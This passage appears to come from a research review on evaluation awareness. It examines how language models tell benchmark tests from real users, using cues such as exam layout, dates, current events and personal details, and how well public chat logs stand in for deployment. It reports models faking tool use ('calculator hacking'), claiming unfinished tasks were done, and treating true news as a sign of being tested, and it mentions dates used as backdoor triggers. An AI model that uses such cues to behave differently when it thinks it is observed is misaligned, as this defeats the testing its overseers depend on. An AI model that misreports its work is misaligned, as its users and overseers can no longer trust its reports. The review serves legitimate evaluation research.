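The original model inferred that a prompt was part of an evaluation more often for WildChat than for MMLU, and only slightly less often for WildChat than for HarmBench. The gap between WildChat and HarmBench could be chance if each figure comes from about 200 answers, as the rounding suggests. The inference is therefore almost no evidence that a harmful request comes from HarmBench rather than a real user. The model noted that a prompt was a test question 4.6 times as often for MMLU as for WildChat, but a student who pastes in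 an exam question could prompt the same remark.

Some of the remarks about WildChat may be correct, because its users sometimes tested the chatbot with jailbreaks. The retrained model gives the sign mostly in response to exam questions, partly because the researchers kept only benchmark answers with the sign and WildChat answers without it for training. This selection reinforced whatever cues the model was already using.

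### Which cues models cite

In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or deployment and explain why. One set had 100 WildChat prompts and 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The other was a balanced set of 200 test and deployment texts. A larger model then sorted the explanations by their main reason, using categories from Needham and colleagues.

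| Model | Artificial content | Layout | Known benchmark | Reasoning about purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 52.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 51.5% | 38.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.5% | 35.5% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0% | 30.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 32.5% | 33.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.0% | 28.0% | 17.5% | 19.5% |

Layout covers features such as multiple-choice options, and artificial content covers invented names and mock data. Together they accounted for at least 90% of the explanations from the three smallest models and 60% to 70% from the others. The larger models' explanations more often cited a known benchmark or a possible reason for asking.

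A model's explanation may not give the real cause of its answer, so the researchers also used integrated gradients. This method moves from a blank input to the actual prompt in small steps and adds up how much each token pushes the model towards answering "evaluation". In Phi-3 Mini, 5% of the tokens accounted for about 70% of the effect, compared with about 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. This is consistent with the larger model relying less on a few markers and more on the text as a whole. However, the test used model-written prompts built around layout and artificial content, so it had little chance of detecting other cues.

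Nearly all the study's categories are reasons to suspect a test, and the only one specific to deployment is for explanations that invent a real-world scenario. The study therefore can't show whether a typo or an incomplete sentence in a WildChat prompt makes a model conclude that a real person wrote it.

One of Li and colleagues' 20 questions asks whether an interaction seems to have emerged naturally, for example through spontaneous phrasing or an informal tone. It was in the best set of questions for four of the six models, which suggests that those models' impressions of spontaneity helped to separate real use from tests.

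### Recognising a test or an exam question

When a study uses WildChat as its deployment data and exam questions as its tests, a high score may show only that a model recognises exam questions. Every GSM8K item is a maths word problem, while mathematical reasoning made up 6.1% of the WildChat opening messages that Zhao and colleagues classified. Labelling every maths problem as a test would separate GSM8K from WildChat with an AUROC of about 0.97. But the same rule would also label a pupil's maths homework as a test and miss every test on another subject. Nguyen and colleagues found the first kind of error in their probe, which gave test-like scores to real requests that resembled benchmark maths questions.

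Filtering the log also changes the comparison. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses only English WildChat prompts and excludes refusals and system messages, which are a developer's instructions placed before the conversation. The language filter is sensible because the benchmarks are in English and 47% of WildChat turns aren't. Without it, a classifier using language alone would reach an AUROC of about 0.74. The refusal filter is harder to defend because chatbots tend to refuse jailbreaks and harmful requests, which are the real messages most like safety tests. Removing them probably makes deployment look easier to recognise than it is. Excluding system messages removes some of the traffic from products built on the chatbot.

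*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how far format explains the scores. The researchers first gave 37 open models 500 of Needham and colleagues' chat transcripts. The best model, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance. Instruction tuning raised AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family, while a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of only about 0.07. Instruction tuning may teach models something about how real conversations differ from evaluations, or it may just make them better at answering the question.

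The researchers then used Devbunova's prompts, which include casually worded test prompts and user requests rewritten as exam questions. The best AUROC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. It correctly labelled more than 90% of the exam-style test prompts but almost none of the exam-style user requests.

This control may be too strict. Real users seldom write requests as four-option questions, so calling one a test is a reasonable guess. The casual test prompts are opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and little in them suggests a test. Even a good judge would often be wrong about both kinds of prompt. The drop therefore shows that models rely heavily on format, but not that format is all they can recognise.

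Probes trained on exam questions can also miss other kinds of test. Devbunova's two probes, including the one trained on varied formats, classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests. These prompts are harmful requests without an exam layout.

Another experiment by Nayan and colleagues suggests that rewording prompts affects a model's answers more than its internal signals. They had a model reword test and deployment prompts in neutral language, and 13 of 36 models became significantly less accurate at telling the two apart. A probe trained on the original wording still separated the reworded prompts with an AUROC of at least 0.98. But rewording leaves the subject unchanged, so the probe may have learned which subjects each group covers.

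Across the open models, AUROC on the chat transcripts did not correlate significantly with AUROC on the format-controlled prompts (−0.18) or with the strength of the internal signal (−0.11). A model that does well on one measure of evaluation awareness may therefore do poorly on another.

### Fine-tuning data and real users

None of these studies directly tests whether a model can tell its fine-tuning data from real users' messages. A model could recognise tests well and still be unable to distinguish a Dolly prompt from a customer's, because much of the success in recognising tests comes from exam layout, which is absent from most of Dolly, Alpaca and Open Assistant.

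The study by Nguyen and colleagues comes closest to testing whether models recognise real conversations, but their deployment class mixes real user queries with instructions written for other purposes. They also used Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, as the control that shouldn't look like a test. The probe separated Alpaca from most of the deception tests, which suggests that synthetic instructions don't look like tests to the model. This result doesn't show whether they look like real users' messages.

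WildChat is also a poor stand-in for deployment for models trained on it. The Olmo 3 fine-tuning mixture includes WildChat prompts, so a prompt used to represent deployment may already be in an Olmo 3 model's training data.

A direct test could use a model whose fine-tuning data is published. Researchers would write new prompts using the same methods as that data, then test whether the model can distinguish them from user messages collected after training ended. They couldn't reuse the original training prompts, because the model might identify those from memory rather than from how they were written. They would also have to match the two groups for subject and length, and remove dates and references to recent events from the user messages.

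## Dates, current events and personal details as signs of deployment

A reference to a recent event can date a message, however it is worded. If a user asks about an election held in March 2026 and the model's training data ends in December 2025, the message can't have come from that data. Length, subject and spelling never provide such strong evidence. But the message could still be a test, because a researcher writing one in April 2026 could also mention the election.

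In the odds formula, a mention of a later event therefore has a likelihood ratio with no upper limit when the alternative to deployment is training, but the ratio may be close to 1 when the alternative is a newly written test. An old benchmark is like training data here, since its questions can't mention anything that happened after they were written.

In practice the ratio for training is finite too, because the model can mistake an invented event for a real one. Training data includes novels, forecasts and synthetic prompts about events that never took place. Suppose 2% of users' messages mention an event after the cutoff, and 0.05% of training prompts mention an invented event that the model can't distinguish from a real one. The ratio is then 40, but the cue is missing from 98% of users' messages.

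| Time cue | Example | Weakness as a sign of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Date in the user's message | a letter dated 3 May 2026 | anyone can write any date, including in training data |
| Mentioned event | a question about last week's election | the model can't check an event it never learned about |
| Product or model version | an error message from a new release | version numbers are predictable, so an invented one can look right |
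| Date in the system prompt | a line giving today's date | software adds it to tests as well |

The pretraining text may also end months before the developers write the last fine-tuning prompts. A fine-tuning prompt can then mention an event that the pretraining text doesn't cover, and the model could mistake the prompt for a user's message. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) argues that only a model's release date firmly limits what it can know, because its knowledge can extend a few months past the cutoff its developer states.

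### Dates in the system prompt

A date in the system prompt does not reliably indicate deployment, because tests can include one too. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, found that chat templates from Meta, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and OpenAI insert a date, almost always the current one. None of the eleven widely used evaluation tools they checked fixes the date by default. A benchmark question that passes through such a template therefore arrives with today's date, just as a user's question would. Providers of commercial models may also add the date without showing it to the user. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5.1 knew the date even when they left the system prompt empty.

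The date affects what models answer. Zahran and colleagues compared pairs of dates between 2024 and 2026 on four benchmarks and six models. In the median case, 6.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, and even moving the date by one day switched 4.3%. Most of the switches cancelled out, so the overall score typically moved by only 2.3 percentage points.

The effect of changing the date looks more like general sensitivity to the prompt than a reaction to being deployed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested nine models with the dates in 2024 and found no trend over the year. For two models on the same multiple-choice benchmark, a given date moved both scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. For one small Llama model, rewording the system prompt made accuracy vary as much as changing the date did.

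Dates far from the present can have a larger effect. Zahran and colleagues searched all years from 0 to 9999 for the dates that most disrupted each model's output. A date in the year 3846 cut one Llama model's score on exam questions by 36.5 points. They attribute such drops mostly to refusals triggered by the date. Switching between ordinary dates made 15% to 32% of successful jailbreaks fail on a smaller Llama model. A safety test can therefore give different results on different days even if the model has inferred nothing about who is using it.

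### What models know about the current date

Developers can also train a model to react to a date. Zahran and colleagues cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024) and Price and colleagues (2024) on the use of dates as backdoor triggers, which are cues that switch on a behaviour the model otherwise doesn't show. A simple trigger needs only a date in the prompt. To react to an unfamiliar event, a model needs some sense of whether the event happened after its training data ends.

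van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured that sense in two ways. In one task, the model continues a sentence that begins "In [year] there". For 1960 it should prefer "was", and for 2060 "will". The first year for which present and future verbs become more probable than past ones is the model's implied current year. Across 13 models with only pretraining, this year was off from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average.

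In the other task, the researchers asked models directly for the current year. Before fine-tuning, the average answers of the OLMo 2 models ranged from 2011 to 2016, although their data ran to 2023. After fine-tuning, they answered 2023 every time. When the researchers added 200 to every year in the fine-tuning data, the answer became 2223. Fine-tuning data therefore largely determines which year a model states, whereas the model's use of tenses comes mainly from pretraining.

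A date in the system prompt affects a model's stated year and its verb tenses very differently. The researchers fine-tuned a small OLMo 2 model with the year in its system prompt, then tested it with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250. It stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. The larger Qwen3.5-27B stated every year correctly, and its tenses matched for 53.3% of them. Most of these years were decades away from the training data, so this test is harder than a normal gap of a year or two. When the prompt gave the year as 2029, the small model passed both tasks. Still, a model can state the correct year and treat part of the recent past as the future.

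Models also tend to assign lower probability to descriptions of events after their training cutoff. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) used 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 to test models trained only on historical text. Average surprisal, which is higher for less probable text, began to rise around the models' cutoffs and was higher for the later period. The signal is less clear for a single message, because an obscure event from before the cutoff can have equally high surprisal. The time between the cutoff and the conversation is also much shorter for a chatbot in normal use, at months rather than a century.

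The training cutoff dates that models give for themselves are unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoff date each developer gives, the one the model gives, and the points at which the model's knowledge of events changes.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April and August 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023, March 2024 |
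| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Command A | July 2024 | June 2024 | February 2023, April 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | none given | September 2023 | July 2024 |

Among ten models from AI21, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere and DeepSeek, eight gave a cutoff earlier than the latest measured change. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for years, so training data contains relatively little about the last months before a cutoff. A model that places its cutoff too early could mistake a prompt from its own training data for a message sent after training.

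### When true news looks invented

A model can also judge a report of an unfamiliar event to be false. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy at checking claims fell from 70.07% on claims from before 2024 to 48.74% on a later set. Differences between the two sets may explain some of the drop, but a model this unreliable on recent claims can't use recent news as firm evidence of deployment.

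In documented cases from 2025 and 2026, models dismissed correct dates and real news as mistakes. In April 2025, users on Google's developer forum complained in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that the model treated real dates as typing errors. When one user asked for help with a server problem, the model kept blaming a wrongly set clock. In January 2026, a Wired journalist asked ChatGPT about the US capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro hours after it happened, and ChatGPT denied it, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web. So Why Don't They?* Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that ChatGPT blamed the user's supposed confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not get the news wrong.

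Gemini 3 went further and treated the user or the whole situation as suspect. When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried it in November 2025, a day before its release, it accused him of trickery for telling it the year. Showing it news articles and search screenshots did not change its response, according to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’*. It accepted the date and apologised once it gained internet access, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*.

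*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from the same month, describes an attempt to edit a newsletter about recent AI news with Gemini 3. The model's reasoning treated the newsletter as fiction, partly because the system prompt gave a date in November 2025 and partly because the text mentioned GPT-5, which it classed as nonexistent. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* reports that in February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro was asked about the US vice president hosting a podcast. It found true reports, but its reasoning concluded that they were probably simulated and that the model was being tested, and cited the date in the prompt as further evidence.

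Gemini 3 sometimes treated a true recent event as evidence of a test, even though such an event is strong evidence that a conversation is not part of training. The date in the prompt, which software routinely adds to ordinary conversations, made this mistake worse.

These cases don't show how often such reasoning occurs, because people are more likely to post strange reasoning than normal reasoning, and Google displays only a summary of it. The reasoning also had little effect in the February examples, where the model nearly always reached a sensible answer. Google's *Prompt design strategies* advises developers who use Gemini 3 Flash to remind it that the year is 2026 and that its knowledge ends in January 2025. With both dates, the model can infer that news it doesn't recognise may simply have happened after its knowledge ends.

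### Old conversations and new models

Public logs raise the reverse problem. LMSYS-Chat-1M ends in August 2023 and the first full release of WildChat ends in May 2024, so a model released in 2026 has probably learned about what those users called new. A logged user might ask whether the newly released GPT-4 is worth paying for, or paste a file with the date in its header.

A researcher who replays such a conversation has to decide what date to give the model. With today's date, the user appears to be asking about a three-year-old product as if it had just come out. With the original date, the prompt contradicts the model's knowledge, because a model that knows about events in 2025 can't be talking to someone in 2023. In live use, only a wrongly set clock would produce that mismatch. Leaving the date out avoids both contradictions, but its absence could look odd if the model's conversations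 with real users always include one.

Old references are weaker evidence than these contradictions. People still paste old code and ask about old software, and many requests, such as one for a birthday poem, contain nothing that dates them. Nobody appears to have counted how many logged messages contain something that does. The count would have to separate messages that mention 2023 from those that claim it is the present, since only the second kind is out of place today.

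The age of a log also matters for models trained on it, such as Olmo 3. Their training data contains references to the products of 2023, which become rarer among their users each year, so such a reference is increasingly a sign of training. The earlier limit of about 7 on the likelihood ratio does not limit this evidence, because it applies only to evidence for deployment.

### Personal details

Personal details seem to point to a real person more directly than dates do. Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, looked for them in 5,000 English WildChat conversations, at most one per IP address, and in 1,000 from ShareGPT. A commercial detector searched for identifying information such as names, addresses and web links. GPT-4 then labelled the WildChat conversations with 21 kinds of task and with sensitive topics that such a detector would miss:

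- academic work, job and visa applications, and financial or company matters
- health, emotions, personal relationships, and sexual content
- hobbies and habits, fandom, politics and religion, and quoted code

The detector flagged more than 70% of the WildChat queries, although Zhao and colleagues had already removed personal details with other software. It flagged 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. Almost 15% of queries mentioned a sensitive topic outside the detector's categories. Hobbies and habits appeared in 8.7% of conversations, health in 4.1%, and politics or religion in 0.7%. The researchers checked 20 of GPT-4's positive labels per topic and found 87% correct on average, but this doesn't show how many cases GPT-4 missed.

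The 70% figure is a poor estimate of how many users reveal something about themselves. Most of what the detector found was names of people and organisations, and many of the names belong to characters in stories. The detector also mislabelled pieces of code as web addresses. Every string it labelled as an international bank account number was something else, though most were private access codes for online services.

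Personal disclosure alone is weak evidence of a real user. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that the kinds of identifying information were distributed similarly in WildChat and ShareGPT, but they included no curated dataset for comparison. A prompt in Alpaca or Dolly can easily contain a name, and simulated users disclose more about themselves than real ones do. Sensitive disclosures may also be overrepresented in WildChat because, as the same study notes, some people may have used the free site to hide their activity from OpenAI.

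Details that the task doesn't need may be better evidence of deployment. In one WildChat example, a user pastes an email about a price of 1.75 instead of 2.00, which someone has also "communicated to Amsterdam". The user doesn't explain what the price is for or who is in Amsterdam. Another user asks what "BLG CQBK FEE" means on a bank statement, and a third pastes a program with its author's email address and a timestamp in the header. These details come from something the person was already doing. Someone inventing a prompt has little reason to include them, and would first have to imagine the situation behind them.

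Inconsistent details are harder to interpret. A real user may give two different ages for the same child by mistake or change plans partway through, but a model can also lose track of a story it is making up. The instructions for grading the realism of test scenarios in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) treat inconsistencies as flaws. They reserve the top score for scenarios with plausible names, contact information and a coherent backstory, and mark down company names like "Tech Company". Test writers who follow such instructions will try to make details specific and consistent. A small contradiction would suggest a real user if they succeed, but a test if they fail.

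Careless details can still reveal a test. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) had models play a fraudulent seller in an online marketplace. Its grading guide's example of test awareness is a model that noticed contact details at example.com, a domain reserved for documentation. Such an address, like the redaction placeholders in public logs, is much stronger evidence against a real user than an ordinary name is for one.

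## What public logs leave out of real deployment

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M mostly record people typing into an empty chat box. A deployed model often receives much more, such as a company's instructions, search results, an uploaded contract or notes from earlier conversations. The logs mostly lack these inputs, so researchers can't use the logs to estimate how strongly the presence or absence of such an input suggests deployment.

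### Inputs that the user didn't type

An operator is a company or person who builds a product on a model, and an API is the interface software uses to send requests to the model.

| Input or use | Example | In the two logs |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's system prompt | a bank's instruction to discuss only its own accounts | rare |
| Tools and their results | a web search and the pages it returns | almost absent |
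| Uploaded files | a scanned letter or a spreadsheet | only as pasted text |
| Memory of earlier sessions | a stored note that the user has two children | absent |
| Long agentic tasks | repairing a program over many steps | almost absent |
| Business and API use | software that sorts each incoming email | some template traffic |

Suppose 40% of a product's conversations have none of these inputs, while a test built from the logs contains only conversations without them. A conversation without the inputs is then 2.5 times as likely to occur in the test as in the product, so their absence is some evidence of the test. A conversation with any of them can't come from that test.

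Some operator instructions do appear in WildChat, but inside user messages. Several of the common templates that Hicke and Tomlinson list have the word "System" at or near the start of the message, apparently because the senders put their instructions and the input into one message.

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) includes the operator's instructions along with the conversations. College teachers on a training course built 217 chatbots on Playlab, a site where people configure a chatbot by writing instructions for it. Of the dataset's 1,726 conversations, 900 are between students or other intended users and the 35 chatbots that the teachers put into use. Among those 35, the median system prompt is 500 words, 32 chatbots have an attached file such as a syllabus, and six have a tool switched on. The median user message is nine words, so the teacher's instructions are typically about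 55 times as long as a user's message, not counting attached files.

The instructions also determine what counts as a failure. Liu and colleagues used a model calibrated against human judgements to label the users' conversations. It labelled the chatbot as skipping a required step in 53.8% of them and giving incorrect content in 10.1%. A reader with only the conversations could not have identified the skipped steps, because only the teacher's instructions list them.

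EduWild also contains 741 conversations that teachers held with their own chatbots, mostly to test them. Researchers can therefore compare people testing a chatbot with people using one on the same site.

| | Intended users | Teachers with their own chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Median words per message | 9 | 7 |
| Median messages per conversation | 7 | 7 |
| Median time before replying | 59 seconds | 33 seconds |
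| Median length of conversation | 3.2 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Resumed after more than 30 minutes | 12.4% | 3.2% |

The two groups differ more in timing than in length. A model could use the timing only if the product added a timestamp to each message, and most training data lacks timestamps. Five chatbots account for 56.4% of the users' conversations, so the figures reflect a few courses more than teaching in general.

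### Earlier conversations

A chatbot with memory can draw on what a user wrote weeks ago. To study such histories, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export all their ChatGPT conversations. Participants had a median of 60 conversations and a mean of 162. By comparison, WildChat had 1.4 conversations per IP address after Hicke and Tomlinson removed the busiest and most widely shared addresses.

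This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the study recruited active users and a person's IP address can change. But even when a WildChat user came back many times, the chatbot had no information from earlier visits. The log therefore can't show how people write to a chatbot that has stored details such as their job or their children's names. People using such a chatbot may leave out background that a new user would have to give, which would make their messages look less complete than WildChat's.

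### Agentic and automated use

Much of what models now do involves little conversation. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) describes how usage shifted within one year from mostly chat to a growing share of long agentic tasks, and concludes that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use Anthropic's models.

The number of turns can vary widely between products, even for the same kind of task. When people write a blog post in Anthropic's ordinary chat or in Cowork, its product for office tasks, the median conversation has 13 rounds. In Claude Code, its programming agent, the median session that produces a blog post has one human prompt. In a table of turn counts, that session would look the same as a WildChat conversation in which someone asked one question and left, although the model may have worked for much longer.

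Automated requests are also more common outside chat sites. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that automated use dominated its API traffic, while people worked back and forth with the model in just over half of conversations on its chat site. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) adds that coding was still moving from the chat site to automated API use. Coding can therefore become rarer in chat logs even if models write more code. A researcher who used only chat logs would then underestimate how strongly a coding request suggests deployment.

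WildChat's template traffic doesn't fill this gap. It comes from people who used a free demo as an API, and their tasks may differ from those of companies that pay for API access. Companies also have reason not to send customer emails to a site that publishes its conversations.

### Who is missing

The logs exclude anyone unwilling to accept the two sites' terms on data collection. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that the logs also skew towards technical users because the interface is unusual. People who used a model only inside a messaging app or a search engine had no reason to visit either site.

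The mix of countries matters as well as the mix of occupations. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's conversations from Pakistan, at 7.2%. Current affairs made up 7.0% in Nigeria, and ways to earn money online made up 5.7% in India. WildChat may well contain such requests, but probably in different proportions. The participants aren't typical either. They do paid tasks online and many are students, which helps to explain the interest in online earning.

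Public logs may contain a smaller or larger share of sensitive requests than real deployment does. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, suggest that conversations people agreed to share may under-represent sensitive uses. However, anonymous access may attract such requests.

Hicke and Tomlinson's subject labels allow a partial check, because the same model labelled both Copilot and WildChat conversations. Health made up 6.5% of conversations among the least active Copilot users and 4.7% among the least active WildChat users. Among the most active users, the shares were 8.0% and 5.8%. This fits the idea that people hold back private matters on WildChat, although Copilot's link to a search engine may also attract questions about symptoms.

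Adult content made up 0.4% of the least active WildChat users' conversations, slightly less than the 0.6% for Copilot. OpenAI's moderation tool found a much higher share of sexual messages in WildChat. The difference is probably mainly because the standard release leaves out flagged conversations, though the labelling model may also have classed some sexual stories as creative writing. The website's traffic may therefore have been unusually sexual even though the released conversations are not.

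### What each log records about a conversation

The two logs also differ in the information that comes with the text.

| Information | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Time | yes | no |
| User identifier | scrambled IP address | none |
| Location | country and state | none |
| Model | exact version | name |
| Sampling settings | yes | no |
| Flagged conversations | only in a version with restricted access | included |

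Sampling settings control how random a model's replies are. Kireyev (2026) reports in *RAW* that LMSYS visitors could change them with sliders, but the site didn't record their choices. At least 99.6% of the WildChat conversations he studied for each model used the default settings.

Zheng and colleagues counted the IP addresses behind LMSYS-Chat-1M but left them out of the release, so other researchers can't group the prompts by user. Kireyev had to group nearly identical prompts instead.

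If a log has no timestamps, researchers can't check whether repeated prompts arrived in a single night, or whether requests follow the calendar as they do in private traffic. Anthropic found that people ask for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average. Conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A request for tax help is therefore stronger evidence of deployment on some days than on others, but a model can use that difference only if it has the date.

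Neither log can show what users would have written next if a different model had replied. Kireyev studied prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and adjusted for the content of the prompts. He had precise estimates for 13 pairings of a model with a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal made the user significantly less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The largest drop was for the original GPT-4. Later messages in a log therefore come disproportionately from conversations in which an old model answered earlier requests. A current model refuses different requests, so different users would continue.

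### Topics in private traffic

Hicke and Tomlinson's comparison covers users of the English version of Copilot who first appeared between April and September 2024, and WildChat conversations through August 2024. GPT-4o-mini assigned the conversations' subjects. The table gives percentages of conversations, weighted so that each user counts equally.

| Subject | Copilot, least active | Copilot, most active | WildChat, least active | WildChat, most active |
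|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 14.9 |
| Programming | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 | 13.1 |
| Business and finance | 9.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Computers and electronics | 9.5 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Home and cars | 4.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Travel | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Creative writing is about six times as common among WildChat's least active users as among Copilot's, while travel is a fifth as common. A request for a story, like a coding request, can therefore suggest either training or deployment, depending on which service is used to represent deployment.

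How conversations are labelled also affects the comparison. Programming makes up about 14% of WildChat in this count, twice the 6.7% that Zhao and colleagues report, although different periods and weights explain some of the gap. Comparing two services labelled by the same model is safer than comparing either with a published figure, because the model is likely to make similar mistakes on both.

People also used Copilot and WildChat for different purposes. Over the six months, fact lookup fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Copilot conversations, and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. In WildChat, over a longer period, fact lookup fell from 32.2% to 16.6% and text generation rose from 22.8% to 55.3%. Some Copilot users typed only the name of a website they wanted to visit, which almost never happened in WildChat. Copilot is part of a search engine, so WildChat may still be a good guide to some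 other chatbots.

Providers' reports confirm that private traffic differs between products. In Anthropic's chat and Cowork traffic, about 35% of conversations are personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used Anthropic's labelling instructions and found that 55% to 64% of their participants' ChatGPT conversations were personal, depending on the country. A 2025 OpenAI study they cite put work at 27% of ChatGPT use worldwide, compared with about 20% in their sample.

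Practical guidance was the largest category in the paper's comparison with OpenAI's breakdown, at 28.8%, followed by seeking information (22.0%), writing (21.5%) and technical help (8.5%). The paper does not make clear whether these figures are OpenAI's or the sample's, but it describes the two breakdowns as close. Either way, writing makes up a much smaller share of ChatGPT use than of WildChat, where Zhao and colleagues' broad writing category covered 61.9%.

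### Length and change over time

Length is harder to compare because providers tend to publish relative figures. Hicke and Tomlinson report the length of Copilot users' sentences only relative to the first day of the study. But their random sample contained 796,838 messages in 175,061 conversations, or 4.6 messages each. If users and the chatbot took turns, that is about 2.3 exchanges, close to WildChat's average of 2.54, even though conversations on the two services are about very different subjects.

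The similarity may not have lasted. User messages per conversation rose by about half in Copilot during the six months and fell slightly in WildChat. Length also depends on what the product can do. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that data-analysis conversations in its WildChat analysis average just 1.39 turns. People might well continue longer with a chatbot that can open their spreadsheet and draw a chart.

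Most of the change in how people used Copilot came from new users with different habits, not from existing users changing how they wrote. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found a larger change within individuals over a longer period. They compared each person's first three active months with their last three, typically 20 months apart. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points. A log from 2023 would therefore be out of date even if the chatbot still had the same users.

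One of the researchers read 400 such conversations and found that nearly all included a request for information, advice or help with a task. The personal details were part of the request, as when someone listed their symptoms before asking what a new medicine does.

### OpenAI's comparison with private failure rates

Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI tested whether WildChat can be used to predict how often a model will misbehave with real users. They took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, each write a new final reply. This is deployment simulation with a public log instead of private conversations. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checked the replies for 19 kinds of failure. Eleven concerned disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and eight concerned other misbehaviour, such as lying about using a tool.

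The study compared predictions based on WildChat with failure rates in OpenAI's production traffic, which it treated as the truth and estimated from at least about 200,000 conversations per model. The predictions were within a factor of 11 of the production rate (1.04 orders of magnitude) 95% of the time. A prediction of 10 failures per 100,000 replies would usually mean a true rate between about 1 and 110 per 100,000. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.65.

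Some of the error in estimating how often rare failures occur comes from chance. If a failure occurs in 3 of every 100,000 replies, a sample of 100,000 replies has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure, but it could easily contain one or six. The estimate would then be wrong by a factor of two or three even if WildChat matched production traffic perfectly.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the companion paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, covers fewer models and compares WildChat directly with recent private data. It reports a mean error of 2.44 times for WildChat and 1.75 times for recent production conversations, where an error of two times means the estimate was double or half the true rate. Using WildChat, a log two to three years old, instead of recent private conversations made the average error about 1.4 times as large.

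| Measure | Post, five models | Paper, three models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error for misbehaviour other than disallowed content, judge sees the model's reasoning | 3.6× | 2.5× |
| The same, judge doesn't see the reasoning | 4.0× | 3.1× |
| Agreement on which models fail more | mean rank correlation of 0.57 | right for 63.9% of pairs |

The last row matters because a log could produce a good correlation across categories just by reproducing which failures are common in every model and which are rare in every model. WildChat also reveals some differences between models, as shown by a rank correlation of 0.57 and 63.9% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. For example, it elicited "calculator hacking" from GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to production. In this failure, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

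The predictions were worst for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll considered most relevant to agentic work, such as claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the mean error of 3.6 times, which covers eight categories, including these six. If the six had an average error of at least 37 times, the average for all eight would be at least 28. The two figures must come from different calculations, and a few extreme misses may account for most of the larger one. A separate statistical test found significantly worse predictions for the agentic categories, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

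WildChat's short conversations may contribute to these errors. About 67% of the sampled conversations had two user turns or fewer, and 3% consisted of a single greeting, which gives the model no task it could falsely claim to have finished.

### Why similar failure rates don't mean similar text

For their main experiments, Williams and colleagues took production conversations only from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. They excluded enterprise, API and employee traffic, temporary chats (which users can choose for privacy), conversations in Codex (OpenAI's programming agent), and any conversation with an attached file. The private data therefore also lacked much of what is missing from public logs, so the results support WildChat as a substitute only for ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

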